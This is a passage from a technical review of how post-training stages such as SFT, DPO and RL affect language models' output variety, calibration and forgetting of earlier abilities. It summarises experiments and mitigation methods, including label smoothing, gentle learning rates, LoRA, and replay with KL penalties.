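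If the amount of training matters more than the source of the text, variety should fall in both series as training continues. If the source matters more, outputs should become less varied in the copies trained on one model's text, while the copies trained on many writers' text should settle near the writers' own level of variety. The researchers would then put some checkpoints from both series through the same DPO and RL. If all of them produced equally uniform outputs, developers who want variety would have to change those later stages, no matter how little SFT they had done.

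## Which part of post-training damages calibration?

Post-training usually makes a model overconfident, meaning it is wrong more often than its probabilities imply. SFT and preference training both seem to contribute, and how much each contributes depends on the data and on how researchers measure confidence. If long SFT were the main cause, light fine-tuning would be a good way to keep a model's probabilities reliable. If the main cause were the switch to rewards and preferences, a developer could do plenty of SFT and change the later stages instead.

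### Why text prediction favours accurate probabilities

Pretraining uses log loss, so a model that gave probability q to the token that came next pays −log q. Suppose that in some kind of context a particular token comes next with frequency p, and the model always gives it probability q. The average loss is

$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probability q equals the true probability p. If p is 0.6, the loss is 0.673 nats at q = 0.6, 0.696 at q = 0.7 and 1.85 at q = 0.99, so near-certainty raises the loss far more than slight overconfidence does.

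For a multiple-choice question, a single token such as "B" is the whole answer, so a model with accurate next-token probabilities is also calibrated about its answers. But the answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

### From tokens to meanings

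Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that log loss can also calibrate a model about the meaning of whole answers. They sample 50 responses to a question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.

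Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by making every wording of its favourite answer less likely on those questions. In general, the adjustment is

$$\tilde p(z\mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ expresses the favourite answer} \\ p(z\mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where z is a response to question x, c is the model's confidence and τ(c) is how far to raise or lower the favourite at that level of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

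The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. A model also has to start adjusting at the first token, so it must be able to predict how likely it is to reach each answer before it writes anything. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they can predict their own answers.

The results of over 650 experiments, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly matched the theory. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. To check the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of each model's own answers from the question alone. The adapters were used only for this measurement,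 not to turn the models into assistants. Models whose answer spread was easier to predict tended to be better calibrated.

Base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. The theory would suggest a loss of calibration here, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation. If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every problem and its mistakes are scattered, the most common answer is almost always right, but the measured confidence is only 60%. This does little harm to someone who takes a vote among many attempts, but it means that staying close to a base model won't by itself produce calibrated reasoning.

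The theory also applies to SFT, which keeps the log loss, but only for questions like those in the SFT data. It gives no guarantee for DPO or RL. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This suggests that the change of objective damages calibration, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO version had also had more training.

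### How large the damage is

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their official post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. For each question, it took the model's most probable answer and used the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities as the confidence. In the table, a "confident error" is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

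| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Resampling often failed to expose the confident errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each error, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

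The finding that post-training damages calibration is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Both the main results and the paper's breakdown by question set show a large rise in calibration error, but post-training lowers accuracy by about 8 to 11 points in the main results and raises it in the breakdown. The confidence measure is also too high for answers of several tokens, because it averages the per-token probabilities. For example, a three-token answer that averages 0.95 per token has a probability of only 0.86 as a whole.

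Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. In a separate test, the base Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors, while the post-trained version made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 when given only the question. For Llama 3 8B, the counts were 18, 637 and 108. Removing the format thus eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral and 85% of it for Llama, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the problem.

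The chat format mattered much less on the multiple-choice test MMLU. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Post-training increased calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively.

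### Asking a model how sure it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that every post-trained model was worse calibrated than its base model, whether they measured confidence by token probabilities or by asking the model. Asking may be the more relevant measure for an assistant, since a user can do the same. The result held for all three questions they tried, which were whether an answer was true, how likely it was as a percentage, and how likely it was in words from "very low" to "very high".

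They also showed the models an answer and changed only who appeared to have given it. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when the same answer was in the user's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points, so it can improve confidence estimates without retraining.

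Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) got a different result for the confidence that models state in words. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. Calibration based on token probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, but calibration of the percentages the models stated improved in six.

The two papers measured confidence in different answers, which probably explains much of the conflict. Proskurina and colleagues measured it only for the answer the model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured it for each of the four options. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer looks well calibrated by the first method if it is usually right. By the second, it is off by 65 points, because only one option in four is correct. Llama 3.1 8B was close to this uniformly confident after instruction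 tuning, with an average confidence of 90% to 92% on all three benchmarks. On easy science questions, where it was right 82% of the time, its calibration error fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. On MMLU, where it was right 68% of the time, the error rose from 16.6% to 23.7%. The apparent improvement on the easy questions came largely because the model's high confidence happened to be close to its accuracy on them.

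### Confidence and variety

Overconfidence and loss of variety could be the same change, since a model that puts most of its probability on one answer has little left for others. Proskurina and colleagues tested a version of this idea. For each question, they had the model write five explanations of its chosen answer, then measured how much the explanations overlapped and what share of their word pairs were distinct.

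In all nine comparisons, instruction tuning made the models more confident in their answers and the five explanations more alike. The share of distinct word pairs fell in six comparisons and rose in three. Confidence and variety were only loosely related on individual questions. On a common-sense test, greater confidence went with a smaller share of distinct word pairs on 62% of questions for Qwen2.5 7B, but on only 36% for Mistral 7B and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. These differences remained when the researchers used only questions where both versions of a model chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length. Changes in the variety of explanations also did not predict changes in calibration.

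So a developer can't use the wording of a model's explanations to check its calibration. But the experiment measured wording rather than ideas, and its multiple-choice questions fixed the possible answers in advance. Variety among open-ended answers might track confidence more closely.

### The amount of SFT or the objective?

Rewards can cause overconfidence even when they are accurate. Suppose a model can narrow a group of questions down to two candidate answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the model gives the first candidate probability q, the average reward is

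$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy always gives the first answer, so it has a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. A KL penalty softens this, but with β at 0.1 the optimum still gives the first answer a probability of 0.92.

SFT can also produce overconfidence, for a different reason. If the data contain one response to each prompt and training repeats them several times, the loss keeps falling as the model assigns those exact responses probabilities closer to 1. This high confidence may then carry over to questions the model can't answer reliably. Log loss protects against this only when the data are broad enough to reflect how often the model would be wrong.

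The clearest evidence that both stages matter comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues tested the model after each stage. Its answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so the confidence figures are comparable. The "share wrong" column is calculated from their percentages of confident right and wrong answers.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Share wrong among confident answers |
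|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| RL with checkable rewards | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Most of the increase in confident errors appeared after SFT, but much of that rise came from the model being confident more often, including when it was right. SFT accounted for about two-fifths of the increase in the share of confident answers that were wrong.

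In a second series, built on Mistral 7B with a recipe similar to the one Nakkiran and colleagues tested, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is weak evidence that SFT preserves calibration, because the SFT model answered in full sentences, which can be phrased in many ways and so rarely average a probability of 0.95 per token. Entropy at the first token, which doesn't depend on answer length, had already fallen from 3.15 to 1.98 nats after SFT. The comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues is still better evidence in favour of SFT, because it grouped answers by meaning and so avoided this problem.

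There is little direct evidence on whether less SFT would have done less damage, and the best of it is old. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the first LLaMA 7B and measured calibration error after each of three epochs. The error generally rose with every epoch of full fine-tuning but hardly changed with LoRA, often moving by about 0.001.

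The training data also mattered. Alpaca, which a GPT model wrote from 175 seed tasks, damaged calibration more than an equal number of conversations written by volunteers. After one epoch on the volunteers' data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration worsened in later epochs. A small amount of SFT may have helped it understand the task.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues then ran RL from preferences on the Alpaca model for another three epochs and saw no significant further harm to calibration. This counts against the view that the objective causes the damage. But they used LoRA for this stage, and LoRA had already prevented most of the damage from SFT, so this is hardly a fair comparison of SFT and RL.

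More recent experiments on the amount of SFT gave less consistent results. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) applied 12 measures of confidence to six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics. Fine-tuning made the measures worse at separating good outputs from bad ones in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. Average token probabilities rose with each epoch, whether or not the outputs improved. Varying the number of examples from 100 to 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 cases, but in only 13 when the number of updates stayed fixed. However, the measures were scored on how well they ranked the outputs. A model that became 20 points too confident in every output would still rank them in the same order, so the experiment could have missed damage to calibration.

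In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), calibration error in a small classifier fell from 9.6% with a tenth of the training data to 4.1% with a fifth. With more data, it followed no steady trend, and the differences were about as large as those between repeated runs.

Even prompting, the lightest method, can harm calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) found that calibration error first rose and then fell as the prompt included more examples, and tended to exceed 0.1 with fewer than four examples. Fine-tuning harmed calibration much more than prompting did.

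The evidence that the amount of training matters is better for preference training. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a Mistral 7B model for ten epochs, and calibration error was 0.282 after the first epoch, 0.354 after the fifth and 0.410 after the tenth. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points over the same period, which could account for over a third of the increase in calibration error. A short run of RL may barely affect calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), two epochs of RL that rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers raised calibration error by 0.006, too little to distinguish from chance.

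In current pipelines, the change of objective probably does more damage, since DPO and RL add to overconfidence even after extensive SFT. But SFT on narrow data also harms calibration, and longer training within each stage generally makes it worse. This gives some support to light fine-tuning, but less to cutting back mainly on SFT.

### Repairing calibration during training

Label smoothing changes the target that SFT aims for. The new target keeps most of the probability on the training token and spreads the rest evenly over the whole vocabulary:

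$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{k=y\} + \frac{\epsilon}{K}\right]\log p_k$$

Here y is the training token, K is the size of the vocabulary, p_k is the model's probability for token k and ε is the amount of smoothing. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the training token has a probability of almost exactly 0.9. Above that, training pushes the probability back down.

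Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned several models with and without label smoothing in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. The table gives calibration error on MMLU.

| SFT data | Llama 3 8B, standard | Llama 3 8B, smoothed | Mistral 7B, standard | Mistral 7B, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
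| OpenHermes | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

Accuracy changed by about a point at most. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports similar calibration gains across languages. The choice of data mattered at least as much as the smoothing. With standard SFT, Llama 3 8B had three times as much calibration error after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes.

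Smoothing helped less on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain that smoothing can only correct overconfidence, and a small model with a large vocabulary cannot easily concentrate its probability.

Smoothing corrects the model's confidence without bringing its distribution back to the base model's, a drawback that multiple-choice tests can't detect. A model that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would pick a random token from the vocabulary one time in ten, so a 100-token response sampled at temperature 1 would almost certainly contain some nonsense. Developers can cut off unlikely tokens when sampling, but that would also remove some of the base model's natural variety.

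Earlier work tried to preserve what the model had learned in pretraining. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) found that RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in hidden words, was fairly well calibrated at that task. They then fine-tuned it to recognise whether two questions meant the same thing. Its confidence rose throughout training, and after three epochs it was nearly 100% confident even on Wikipedia passages, to which the task didn't apply.

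One study compared several ways of keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained version. On pairs of Twitter posts, which differed from the training data, ordinary fine-tuning had a calibration error of 10.1%. LoRA reduced it to 8.6%, and a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values reduced it to 8.0%. The best method continued training the model on its original word-filling task, using Wikipedia text, and added a KL penalty towards the pretrained model's predictions. This reduced the error to 1.3% with no loss of accuracy. LoRA made calibration worse on one of the other tasks, so training fewer parameters did not reliably improve it. Keeping the model's predictions on general text close to the original worked better than keeping its weights close, at least in a small classifier.

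For preference training, Huang and colleagues capped how far DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and lowered the cap where the reference model was unsure. After ten epochs, the model made 1,480 confident errors, compared with 2,137 under ordinary DPO, and accuracy held at 47.6%. Calibration error still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so the cap only slowed the damage.

### What would separate the causes

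The missing experiment would be a long SFT run on a recent base model, with checkpoints saved throughout, starting after the first few hundred examples. Researchers would then continue training from several of those checkpoints in four ways: more SFT, DPO, RL that rewards right answers, and RL that also scores the model's stated confidence. The last could use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is lowest on average when the probability is accurate. All the branches would need to use the same questions and, as far as possible, reach the same KL divergence from the base model.

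If the amount of training damages calibration, calibration error should grow along every branch. If the damage comes from the objective, a model trained by RL with the Brier score should stay calibrated, while one rewarded only for correct answers should become overconfident, even when both have drifted equally far from the pretrained model. The researchers would have to test on questions unlike the training data and measure confidence both by grouping sampled answers by meaning and by asking the model how confident it is, because the existing results depend so much on the method.

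None of this is especially difficult. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests it hasn't been a priority because developers mostly don't measure calibration, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On such a benchmark, a model with a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing, however much fine-tuning it has had.

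## Is forgetting the price of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do. Estimates of the average drop range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Much of that variation seems to come from how developers train, especially how large a step they take at each update.

### How much models forget

A model's average score can hide losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks individual questions, counting how many a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and how many changed from wrong to right.

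On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If its accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, the share of questions that luck alone moves from right to wrong is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

Some answers change from right to wrong because the model's first answer was a lucky guess. The share of such answers can be estimated because, on a test with k options, wrong guesses are k − 1 times as common as lucky ones. Luck moves the same share from wrong to right. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 16% of answers changing from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. Luck accounts for 2% in each direction, so the model has lost the ability to answer 14% of the questions and gained it for 4%, although its accuracy fell by only 10 points.

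Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of general knowledge and culture, while mathematics scores improved. Training base models to reason brought larger gains in mathematics and logic, with a similar amount of forgetting. Forgetting was greatest in the culture category, but that category has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

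Assistants trained further on small reasoning datasets, including LIMO's, forgot little and gained little. Results varied with large datasets. Models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot, but some trained on a broader mix did better.

These figures may overstate forgetting, because the correction accounts for guessing but not for random sampling. The models answered at a temperature of 0.6. A question that a model gets right 70% of the time has a 21% chance of going from right to wrong between two tests, even with no training in between.

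Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reported much heavier losses. They compared 19 fine-tuned models with their starting models and found that SFT lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Eight of the fine-tuned models specialised in mathematics, eight in coding and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. The table shows some of the scores.

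| Specialism | General capability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | School mathematics in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | Following instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding | Planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
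| Nutrition | Noticing that a prompt isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

Without the two nutrition models, the average loss is 23.7 points. Those models had learned to answer everything with nutritional values, and they responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. The other models are specialists too, and Harmon and colleagues also found heavy forgetting after narrow training on code. The 33-point figure describes what a specialist can lose, and a general assistant will usually lose less.

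### The same gain with far less forgetting

Most of the models in those two studies had been trained by other developers in many different ways, whereas Joshi and colleagues ran the training themselves and varied it systematically. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already an assistant, for two epochs on three new tasks: chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool, and multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples that contribute to each update). They then tested nine earlier capabilities: coding, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), and refusal of harmful requests.

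On the tool task, a harsh run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, while a gentler run used 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 16. The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, which is one question on the 97-question test, but averaged 9.27 points higher across six old capabilities. Instruction following fell from 73.3% before training to 69.9% after the gentler run and 40.1% after the harsh one.

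The gentle run forgot less even though it made about four times as many updates. Both runs went through the same 4,046 examples twice, which takes about 506 updates in batches of 16 and 126 in batches of 64. Joshi and colleagues add that severe forgetting starts early in training, so cutting the number of epochs wouldn't have prevented it. This supports light fine-tuning in the sense of smaller updates, but not fewer updates.

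It also challenges the claim in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* that SFT causes forgetting because it trains on responses from outside the model. Joshi and colleagues repeated experiments from *Retaining by Doing* with its released data. The table shows the percentage-point change for Llama 3.1 8B on the new task and its average change on five others.

| New task | Method | New task | Other tasks |
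|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | SFT, harsh | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| | SFT, gentle | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| | RL | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | SFT, harsh | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| | SFT, gentle | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| | RL | +21.4 | −2.0 |

For each task, the harsh and gentle SFT runs used the same off-policy data, so the source of the responses can't explain the difference between the runs. RL still did slightly better on instruction following, where it learned more and lost about the same amount. It also did better on general knowledge with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, where it gained 8.7 points and lost 0.1, while gentle SFT gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

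The objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which had already compared SFT and RL across many settings. Joshi and colleagues didn't rerun its mathematics task, where SFT had caused the most forgetting.

Their main comparison was between SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains a model on its own outputs. To choose the settings for each method, they used a joint score:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

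Δ_new is the change in accuracy on the new task, and Δ_old is the change in average accuracy on the nine earlier capabilities, which is usually negative. A 30-point gain on the new task with a 5-point average loss on the earlier capabilities gives a score of 25. The settings with the highest score on one set of questions were selected, and results were reported on another set, except on the small tool test.

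| New task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss | SDFT, gain | SDFT, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On chemistry, choosing the settings by the new task alone would have raised SFT's score on that task by another 2.2 points and lowered its performance on prior tasks by another 7.1 points. The overall pattern was the same for the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

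The bar exam is the exception, because SFT could not learn it well without forgetting. SDFT learned more and forgot less. When forgetting was limited to an average loss of 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the exam, while SDFT could gain 18.5. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks. On-policy training therefore still seems to help when gentle SFT isn't enough, though it isn't the only way to avoid forgetting.

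The joint score can also hide specific losses. The SFT model chosen for chemistry lost only 1.4 points on average, but its instruction following fell from 73.3% to 64.2% while its coding improved. A developer who cared mainly about instruction following would need to give it more weight in the score.

### Why small steps might do less damage

Most experiments on forgetting start from assistants, but Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, used four base models of about 1 billion parameters. They trained each one on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, at several learning rates and compared the results at the same training loss. The models always lost some general ability after SFT. At higher learning rates, they lost more, and their internal representations moved further from the originals.

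To find out why, they examined single updates. As a step gets larger, the extra reduction in loss shrinks, while the representations keep moving roughly in proportion to the step. Suppose a step of size α lowers the loss by α − α²/2 and moves the representations by α. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, which is 1.11 units of movement per unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, which is 2 units of movement per unit of improvement. A series of small steps could reach the same loss with little more than half the movement.

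This would explain how a model can train for longer and forget less. It doesn't fully explain the forgetting, because a representation can move without the model losing an ability. But movement and forgetting occurred together in all four models.

### When small steps teach nothing

A low learning rate can protect a model from forgetting by preventing it from learning. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 16 to 256 examples to label the part of speech of each word in a sentence. At learning rates of 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, the model lost much of its ability to answer general questions within a few training steps. At 10⁻⁴, it avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task.

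The lowest learning rate that Bohnet and colleagues tried was the highest that Joshi and colleagues tried, and ten times the rate of the gentle tool run. Learning rates don't transfer neatly between models and training software, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The amount of data may matter more. Joshi and colleagues had 1,501 to 4,046 examples per task, enough for hundreds of small updates. Bohnet and colleagues also showed single training runs with little tuning, and they say the results at their lowest rate might hint at settings that allow learning without severe forgetting.

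Repeating a small dataset for longer at a low learning rate may not be enough to learn a task well. Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low rate helped slightly on chemistry, but the results still fell short of the best two-epoch runs at higher rates. Some tasks may need larger steps, in which case the developer has to protect the model's old capabilities in another way.

### Does drift predict forgetting?

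*RL's Razor* proposed that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. Joshi and colleagues didn't test this, because they tracked weights and training loss but not KL divergence. Their gentle runs may have caused less forgetting because they kept KL divergence lower.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the claim on models learning from documents. One dataset held 5,000 invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew, and the other held 3,226 biomedical documents. For a Llama and a Qwen model, they correlated the average KL divergence per token on the training data with the loss of ability in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive on the news stories, from 0.22 to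 0.54, but three of the four were negative on the biomedical documents, the lowest at −0.55.

Each correlation uses only six fine-tuned models. With so few, a correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.81 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these came close. The biomedical documents also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less forgetting to predict. These results are a reason to doubt that the law is strong in every setting, but they don't refute it.

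Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) raise the other challenge in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with RL. The RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. They also looked for each model's circuit, the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) it relied on for the task. The RL model kept about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and the SFT model kept 52%.

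This is a less direct test than it seems. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on prompts for the old abilities, whereas the law is about divergence on prompts from the new task. They identified the circuits using chemistry questions, so the overlap is little evidence about the parts of the network that handle other abilities, such as coding. And because RL started from the SFT model, it may have repaired earlier damage rather than avoided causing any.

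A few direct tests may give developers a better warning of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that testing on three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts, led them to the same settings as testing all nine capabilities. They chose the three benchmarks using the chemistry task and confirmed the result on the other two tasks.

### Lost abilities or unused ones

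A model that fails a test after fine-tuning may still have the ability and not use it. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, which argues that fine-tuning skews a model's guess about which task it faces and doesn't erase its capabilities. Tang and colleagues use a formula that makes the idea precise:

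$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,\theta)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response and θ is a task the model might think it faces. Suppose a model answers 80% of history questions correctly when it treats them as questions, and never when it treats them as something else. If fine-tuning cuts the chance that it treats them as questions from 95% to 20%, its score falls from 76% to 16%. Its knowledge of history hasn't changed at all.

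In many of the failures, the model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to prompts that call for something else. After learning to label parts of speech, Gemma began to label the words in other tasks' instructions instead of following them. Harmon and colleagues saw models trained on code answer a general question and then continue into code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which showed the model what format to use, removed much of the apparent forgetting.

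The measured loss also depends on the kind of test. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, but by 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. This fits the idea that models mostly lose the ability to produce an answer in the right form. Some of the damage may not be explained by format, however, since fixed-option scores also fell, and in the harsh tool run the score on a multiple-choice test of factuality dropped from 47.9% to 36.1%.

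Another explanation, from Padmanabhan and colleagues, is that fine-tuning an assistant pushes it back towards its base model. They measured how much post-training had improved each of seven abilities, then how much each one fell after further SFT on the news stories. The gains and losses had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Some abilities that post-training had weakened also recovered. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 56.5% in the base model to 47.4% after post-training, then rose to 53.9% after SFT on the news stories.

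This pattern can't show whether recent skills are fragile or written answers are. The abilities that post-training had improved most were instruction following, mathematics and coding, which all require a written response, while most of the others were tested with a fixed set of answers. Either way, forgetting in an assistant is partly the loss of earlier post-training, and it may leave the knowledge from pretraining mostly intact. An assistant that has "forgotten" may therefore score more like its base model, which matters to anyone who wants to stay near that model.

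### LoRA's trade-off

LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, so developers have often assumed that it protects a model's existing knowledge. Bohnet and colleagues trace this view to a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that full fine-tuning can do better on the new task, while LoRA keeps more of the old abilities.

Padmanabhan and colleagues mostly found the same on their news stories. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about the stories from 15.5% to 40.9% and lowered instruction following from 80.7% to 65.8%. LoRA reached 35.6% and lowered instruction following only to 75.9%. But with the 3-billion-parameter version, LoRA learned slightly more than full fine-tuning and forgot less. They used the same learning rate for every method on a given model. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge found that LoRA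 usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so part of its advantage here may come from taking smaller effective steps.

LoRA protects general knowledge less well as the number of training examples grows. In the part-of-speech experiment, LoRA preserved this knowledge with 64 examples, while full fine-tuning reduced it to zero. With 512 or more examples, LoRA's accuracy on general questions declined too, and it was lowest where the model had learned the new task best.

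In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found severe forgetting even in a small LoRA run. They trained Qwen2.5 assistants of four sizes on 1,000 examples from each of five tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the models, yet the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 15.4 points. Each task had only as many examples as LIMA's dataset, so training few weights on few examples doesn't guarantee that a model will forget little.

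### Replay with a KL penalty

Riemer and colleagues removed most of this loss with replay, which mixes earlier data into fine-tuning, and a KL penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Companies rarely release their pretraining data, so the team replayed text from an open collection of web pages instead.

The table shows averages over all four models and five tasks. The gain measures how much closer in meaning the responses came to the reference answers. Before fine-tuning, the models scored about 81 out of 100 on this measure.

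| Web texts per training example | β | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Replaying one web text per example and adding a weak penalty cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.8 without reducing what the models learned. A stronger penalty stopped forgetting altogether but slowed learning. Replaying one text per example roughly doubles the computation. Replaying three roughly quadruples it and reduced forgetting by another 0.8 points. Seven texts brought no further benefit on average.

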